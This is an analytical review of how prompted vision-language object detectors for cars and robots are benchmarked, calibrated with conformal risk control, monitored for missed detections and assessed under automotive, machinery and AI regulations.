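In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) proposed a test for developers to run before they install a vision-language model in a vehicle. They took 1,000 daytime front-camera images from the Boston part of nuScenes and relabelled them by hand, marking cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians, and traffic lights with their colour. Each model had to list every object in an image, repeating the name if there was more than one of the same kind. Software then compared the model's list with the hand labels, using WordNet, a database of English words,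 to match synonyms.

The error ratio is the number of overlooked and invented objects divided by the total number of objects in the image and in the model's list, counting matching objects once. If an image shows two cars and a pedestrian and the model lists a car and a bicycle, it has overlooked one car and the pedestrian and invented the bicycle. That is three errors out of four objects, so the ratio is 75 per cent.

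| Model | Images with no errors | Average error ratio | Objects invented | Objects overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.3% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.8% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 41.0% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models were old when the study appeared in September 2026, so the figures are not a guide to current models. The method is more useful, though it has gaps. It doesn't require boxes, so if a model misses one car and reports another where there is none, its list is still correct. The ratio also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although missing a cyclist is usually worse than reporting one that isn't there. Even if a model made no errors on 1,000 independent images, the upper bound on its error rate per image would be 0.3 per cent.

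One line of the prompt also contains a safety decision: "Do NOT include objects or pedestrians on sidewalks." The people who labelled the images followed the same rule, so if a child stands at the kerb, about to run into the road, a model that reports the child is marked wrong. A car that used this prompt could get full marks without warning its planner about the child. Reviewers should therefore check each line of the prompt against the hazards, and the labels should follow the written definition of a pedestrian instead of the prompt.

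The second study, *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026), tested ten large models on images chosen to be difficult. The dataset, PeSOTIF, has 1,126 frames with rain, snow, glare and unusual objects such as overturned trucks. SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, which the standard ISO 21448 covers. It concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't cope with the conditions. The prompt listed 11 classes and asked for the centre, width and height of each box. The study also ran two ordinary detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4, for comparison.

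Gemini 3 did best of the ten, with a mAP of 0.695 at an IoU of 0.5, higher than either detector's. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, it scored 0.407, slightly below RT-DETRv4's 0.420. On images with artificial disturbances, YOLOv5 had the highest mAP at an IoU of 0.5, and RT-DETRv4 found the most objects.

Gemini 3's lead depended on a ruler that the researchers had drawn along the top and left edges of the images so that the models could read off coordinates. Without it, Gemini 3's mAP fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 beat every language model on all measures. A developer who tests a model with such marks also has to add them to the images it receives on the vehicle.

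The prompt also had no field for a confidence score, and AP depends on ranking boxes by confidence, so the comparison with ordinary detectors isn't exact. Zhou and colleagues consider the models too slow for real-time driving and suggest using them to check another detector's output. Newer models may well do better on the same images, but a developer would have to rerun the test to find out.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

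Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled examples to add a statistical guarantee to a finished model. One of them, conformal risk control, can set a detector's threshold. The developer runs the detector on $n$ labelled calibration images and calculates $L_i(\tau)$, the share of objects it misses in image $i$ at threshold $\tau$. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

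$$\frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted average share of misses. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 499 calibration images and a limit of 2 per cent, the shares may add up to at most 9. That could be nine images in which the detector misses everything, or 36 in which it misses a quarter of the objects.

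The method guarantees that the expected share of misses in a new image is at most $\alpha$ if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new image is then no more likely to be a hard one than any of the others. The method makes no assumption about how the detector works, but the guarantee holds only on average over images and possible calibration sets, not for each image. It is also weaker than the 95 per cent bound on a miss rate. Strict limits require many calibration images, with at least 9,999 needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000, even if the detector misses nothing in them.

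In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extend the method so that it first sets a confidence threshold, then a margin around each box and a set of possible class names. They tested it on COCO with 2,500 calibration images. With a 2 per cent error limit for the first step, DETR kept 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on how they measured errors. Both measures compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so three boxes on a fence could make up for three missed people at this step. The method also places no limit on false detections.

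Such a guarantee can bring many false detections in driving images. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied the first step to a closed-set detector with a limit of 20 per cent misses, this time counting an object as detected only if both its place and class were right. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night, because night images are not exchangeable with daytime ones. Calibrating separately for night brought misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far too many for a car to act on.

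They then developed a rule that starts from the number of false alarms, $\lambda$, that a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability $p$ of being a real object, discarding it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$ and keeping it costs $1-p$. The system should therefore keep the box if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

A user who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss keeps every box that has at least a 10 per cent probability of being correct. This rule makes the trade-off explicit, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate. Taylor and colleagues still plan to add a guarantee on misses.

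A developer who changes the prompt needs to recalibrate even if the images stay the same, because every $L_i$ was calculated from the old prompt's scores. OWL-ViT, for example, can detect someone with the prompt "person" but miss them with "human" at the same threshold. If the written definition hasn't changed, the developer can keep the labels, run the new prompt on the calibration images and calculate a new threshold. A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the best should calibrate it on images that weren't used to choose it.

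Adding a name can also require recalibration, and the need is easy to overlook. When Munim and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of one version of CAT-Seg, the average number of labels it returned per pixel rose from 1.91 to 2.16, so its output looked slightly more cautious, but it would have needed 3.47 to stay within the 10 per cent limit. Calibrating once with the longest possible list doesn't always help. When they calibrated SED with 845 names and then gave each image its own shorter list, the error rate reached 18.8 per cent in the worst case.

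OWLv2 avoids this problem because it scores each name separately, but the old guarantee doesn't cover the new name. Munim and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each name, which takes about 20 labelled images per name at their 10 per cent limit.

### Predicting misses during operation

Even a well-tested detector will sometimes miss people, and an empty output looks the same whether the road is clear or the detector has failed. A monitor is meant to detect such failures while the machine is running.

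Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tried a simple monitor based on repeated answers. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o checked whether the first list agreed with the other four. GPT-4o approved 62 of the 1,000 first lists, 57 of them correct. By the researchers' count, it rejected another 633 correct lists, so it approved only 8 per cent of the correct ones. That count is doubtful, because in their main test LLaVA listed the objects correctly in only 78 images. The method also has a basic weakness, because it can't detect an omission repeated in all five lists, such as a cyclist the model overlooks every time.

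In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) instead trained a monitor on a detector's actual misses. They ran YOLOv8, a closed-set detector, on COCO images of people and marked an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. The monitor combines YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model trained without labels. It turns them into two vectors and warns if their cosine similarity is low.

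The researchers set the monitor to raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people across all the test images, and 84.5 per cent of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor doesn't find the people YOLOv8 missed, so the vehicle still needs a safe way to respond to a warning, such as slowing down. At ten frames a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds on a road where YOLOv8 was finding everyone.

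The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Averaged over six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons and tattoos, the share rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The bad-weather result matters more for cars, which need a reliable warning in those conditions.

Nobody appears to have tested this monitor on a prompted detector. In a late-fusion detector such as OWLv2, the image features don't depend on the prompt, so a monitor that uses only those features would give the same result for "person" as for a misspelling that finds nobody. The monitor would need the prompt or the detector's scores as an extra input, and its developer would have to train it on the misses of the version in use. Zimmermann and colleagues note that running a second large model on every frame takes considerable time, and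 suggest checking only some frames.

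## What certification asks for

After testing a detector, a developer may also need certification, in which an approval authority or an independent assessor checks the evidence against a law or a standard. Standards are mostly voluntary, although laws often accept compliance with a standard as evidence. Most of these laws and standards set requirements for a whole vehicle or machine, so the developer has to work out what they mean for the detector.

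### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the standard on malfunctions. Its scope, as given in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. The standard therefore offers little help if a detector misses a woman on crutches because "pedestrian" matches her poorly, since no part has malfunctioned. It does apply if a memory fault corrupts the prompt file. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2011), the part on supporting processes, also covers configuration and change management, which means recording the prompts and controlling every edit. Both documents belong to the first edition; the current edition includes ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), and a working group is drafting a third, with texts such as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*.

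ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, does cover the case of the woman on crutches. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard deals with insufficient specification, insufficient performance and foreseeable misuse. The specification is insufficient if nobody put "ladder" in the vocabulary, and the performance is insufficient if the prompt is there but the detector scores the ladder too low. Foreseeable misuse includes an operator typing "human" instead of the tested prompt, "person". SOTIF does not cover deliberate attacks on the prompts.

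The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a test drive shows that a car fails to detect ladders, so the developer adds "ladder" to the vocabulary. With Grounding DINO, this addition can change the scores for "pedestrian", so the developer can no longer assume that scenarios that passed with the old vocabulary would still pass.

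ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers the requirements for an AI component, its data, and the argument that connects the evidence. A company that downloads SAM 3 can document its own test recordings thoroughly, but it depends on what Meta has disclosed about the training images. UL 4600, a US standard first issued in 2020 for self-driving products, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark for a detector.

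None of the four appears to contain requirements written for a component that receives its classes as text. ISO 21448 (SOTIF) still applies to a dangerous miss, whatever kind of model causes it. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that driving features based on vision-language models fall outside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because the standards give so little concrete guidance on verifying them. But developers do lack an agreed method for showing that a vocabulary is complete or that a wording is safe.

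### Standards for robots

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, intended partly for industries without a standard of their own. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they may fail. IEC has prepared a third edition to replace the one from 2010. Machine builders often use ISO 13849, whose main part dates from 2023 and has a similar scale from a to e. At level d, which is common for industrial robots, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average.

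That figure mainly concerns hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. A camera and processor can meet it even if the detector running on them misses one person in ten. If an assessor demanded the same rate for missed people, the company would need about three million hours of operation without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector met it. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to reach that total, and someone would have to check that they had missed nobody. The company would have to start the count again if it changed the prompt.

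ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots, so it doesn't cover the delivery robot on the pavement. The standard allows a robot to share space with people if, for example, the robot slows down and stops as someone approaches. The function that detects the person must then meet the required performance level. Builders usually use a safety laser scanner to detect people. If a prompted detector only helps the robot choose a better path within the scanner's limits, the builder doesn't have to certify the detector for the safety function.

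### Laws on automated vehicles

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for vehicles that drive themselves in fixed areas, on fixed routes or in car parks. The driving system must detect and respond appropriately to relevant objects and events. The regulation lists examples such as wheelchair users, scooters, debris and lost cargo. The list is explicitly open-ended, so the requirement covers both a person on a mobility scooter and a ladder in the lane. The regulation also treats false and missed detections as a safety matter even when nothing is broken, much as SOTIF does.

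The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where such data exist. The overall risk must not be higher than with manual driving in comparable services. These provisions apply to the driving system as a whole and do not set a miss rate for the detector or a list of class names. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. Manufacturers can now produce vehicles with automated valet parking in large series, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

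The UN's vehicle forum approved Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement objected within six months. That many objections seem unlikely, since more than half of the 62 parties voted and all who voted were in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The article also reports that an official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

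The UN rules rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to meeting records in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations. A manufacturer can therefore build its safety case around its own vocabulary, but the case depends heavily on how the manufacturer defines the categories.

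Experts disagree about whether "other road user", one of the central terms, should include animals. An expert from the organization Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that it should, and some others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft regulation already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists one proposal for the accompanying guidance that would count children and animals as road users who may not behave predictably, and another that would name both as examples of safety-relevant objects. A manufacturer faces a similar choice when it writes the vocabulary. The single prompt "animal" may work badly for some species, and a list of species will leave others out.

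China has its own mandatory standard for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

### Machinery law and the AI Act

In the EU, factory robots come under the Machinery Directive of 2006 until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cites a human-detection vision system as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

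The regulation also covers software that acts as a safety component, and it treats "self-evolving" systems separately, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. An outside body must assess a safety component whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a frozen detector, because machine learning produced its behaviour but that behaviour doesn't evolve by itself once the machine is in use.

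The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including rules on data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

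Neither date applies directly to a detector in a car or a factory robot. Road vehicles are in Section B of the annex, so the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for vehicles. The Omnibus moved machinery there too. Under the text reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes this change because workers can die if such AI fails. EUROGIP sees it as an attempt to reorganize the duties without removing them, but notes that the effect depends on rules the Commission still has to write.

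The rules on data could be a particular problem for a company that uses someone else's detector. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. No robot maker could check the roughly two billion web images behind OWLv2 against these criteria, even with full access to them. It could check the images it uses for fine-tuning and testing, but whether that is enough will depend on the Commission's wording.

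### A safety case for a closed-set detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a closed-set pedestrian detector. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK brakes when radar finds an object on a collision course and a YOLO network identifies it as a pedestrian from the camera image.

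The safety case is an argument that the network is safe enough for this use under a narrow set of conditions. It starts from the requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The researchers identified two hazards, which are that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, and that it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, which the driver can do nothing about. They therefore required the network to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, and to reject false positives that don't resemble its training data.

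More detailed requirements turn these into numbers. Within 50 metres, the network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it must identify them with 93 per cent accuracy, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and produce at most one false positive per thousand images. At ten images a second, that limit would allow one false positive every 100 seconds, but only while the radar is tracking something on a collision course. The requirements also limit repeated mistakes. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

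For the rest of the case, the researchers followed AMLAS, a University of York method that goes from requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. It requires 34 pieces of evidence, ranging from datasets and logs to written arguments. The data specification follows from the requirements for the network and, under AMLAS, must address whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The SMIRK dataset has separate parts for development, internal testing and final verification, and the verification images must not influence training. Reviewers from the partner organizations formally inspected both the system requirements and the data specification. An assessor can therefore trace a test result back through the data and the requirements to the hazard.

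Borg and colleagues found that simulated data were especially limiting for negative examples, because a simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, while a real road can have almost anything on it. The safety case for SMIRK went through workshops and scientific peer review, but this was not an approval for road use, and the researchers stress that nobody should put the system in a real vehicle.

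### Replacing SMIRK's detector with a prompted one

If the researchers replaced SMIRK's network with OWLv2 and the prompt "pedestrian", the braking requirement and the two hazards would stay the same, but much of the evidence would no longer apply.

| Part of the safety case | SMIRK's own network | OWLv2 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "pedestrian" | Labels in the training images express the developers' choice | Captions follow no agreed definition, so the developers must write one for the tests |
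| Training data | Developers specify, generate and log the images | Supplier chose the images, and the developers cannot inspect them all |
| Rejection of unfamiliar input | Developers compare the input with the training data | Developers have no complete training set for the comparison |
| Independent test images | Developers keep them separate | Developers can be sure only of images that they keep private or record after the model's training |
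| Development log | Covers training | Covers only the choice of prompt and threshold, unless the supplier shares its own log |
| Test results | Apply to the trained network and its settings | Apply to the model, prompt and settings together |

The requirement to reject unfamiliar input would be the hardest to meet. SMIRK has a check, called a safety cage, that flags images unlike anything in the training data. With OWLv2, it would flag hardly anything because the training set is so large. The developers could fit the safety cage to their own recordings of country roads, but it would then flag only what is unusual on those roads. It might also reject a person on a mobility scooter and prevent SMIRK from braking for them.

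The developers can more easily narrow the other gaps by writing a definition, making new recordings and logging every prompt they try. But if OWLv2 misses people in dark clothes at dusk, they can't look up whether the training data contained enough examples of them. They have to rely on test results for that condition, and someone has to think of testing it.

### Safety cases for models that take instructions

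*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, March 2026) proposes two reusable arguments, or patterns, for cars whose models turn camera images and a passenger's instructions directly into driving actions. One is an argument that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is that it accepts safe ones. A car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless.

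Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, such as turning at an intersection, overtaking or reversing, until the developer can support each part with evidence. The researchers extended the usual hazard analysis to find these situations. For each situation, they listed what could go wrong with a dangerous instruction and what should happen with a safe one. They applied the method to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

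The safety case for a robot that accepts new detector prompts could use the same two arguments. The robot should reject "ignore the mannequins" and accept "avoid the coffee spill". But these patterns concern whether a requested action is safe, and a detector prompt can fail even when the request is sensible, as with the caution tape. The safety case would therefore also need evidence that the detector finds the right objects for each accepted phrase.

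### When a prompt edit is a design change

For the safety case, any prompt edit that can alter detections is a design change. The law may treat it differently.

The EU rules for automated vehicles require the manufacturer to identify the software that is relevant to approval. Updates must follow UN Regulation No. 156, which counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects an approved system and, if so, return to the approval authority. Changing a prompt that determines whether the car recognizes wheelchair users would clearly affect such a system. But because the manufacturer makes the assessment, the authority might never hear of a prompt edit that an engineer considered minor. The vehicle must also record its software version at events such as collisions, which helps investigators only if the version number covers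 the prompts.

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. The term includes digital changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee and that create a new hazard or increase a risk, but only if they also require new guards or protective devices that involve the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Suppose a factory replaces "person" with "worker" in its prompt and its robot starts to miss visitors. The edit makes the robot more dangerous, but the factory can fix this by restoring the old prompt, without adding a guard. On a literal reading, the edit might not be a substantial modification.

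The AI Act's definition is broader and includes any unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. Such a change requires a new assessment. The Commission does not have to carry the provision on new assessments over into machinery law, but it must carry over Article 17, which requires a procedure for managing modifications.

Both definitions exempt changes that the manufacturer planned for. A manufacturer could therefore test several complete vocabularies, include them all in the original assessment and switch between them later. It shouldn't be able to avoid new assessments by declaring that users may enter any noun phrase, because it would have no test results for most phrases.

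### Whether a prompted detector can be certified

There appear to be no publicly known cases of a prompted detector being certified for a safety function. This is only weak evidence that none has been, because manufacturers don't always publish the details of their approvals.

One can argue that an assessor should treat a frozen model with a frozen vocabulary like any other learned component. It takes an image and returns boxes, and with a late-fusion detector the developer can store the text vectors and leave the text encoder out of the vehicle. A closed-set network is no easier to interpret, and an assessor can test both on the same recordings. Regulators are considering a similar issue for end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into driving actions. According to a summary by Japan listed on GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies broadly agreed that Regulation No.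 185 applies to these models and that they don't need special treatment. Training data and retraining are still under discussion.

The opposing argument is that no test covers every situation, so an assessor also needs to know how the developers built the component. SMIRK's assessor can see which kinds of pedestrians were in the training data and ask for more tests on those that were rare. With a prompted detector, the assessor may know little about the training images, and the people who wrote the captions had no shared definition of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that only about half of the testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable without a specification, which supports this concern.

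The undefined concept seems the easier problem to solve, because the company can test the detector against its own written definition.

How much the unknown training data matters depends on how strong a claim the company makes. To show that the delivery robot misses fewer than 1 per cent of meetings, the company needs at least several hundred independent and representative recordings. If the detector was not trained on those recordings, the statistical bound holds regardless of what else it was trained on. To show fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours, the company would need far more testing than is usually practical before release. The assessor would then want other reasons to trust the detector, and a documented training set could provide some. But nobody can calculate a miss rate from a list of training images, so a closed-set detector would face much the same difficulty.

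A prompted detector is therefore easier to certify when another system, such as the delivery robot's lidar, protects people if the detector fails. An assessor would have good reason to refuse approval for a car that braked for people only when its detector matched them to the word "pedestrian".
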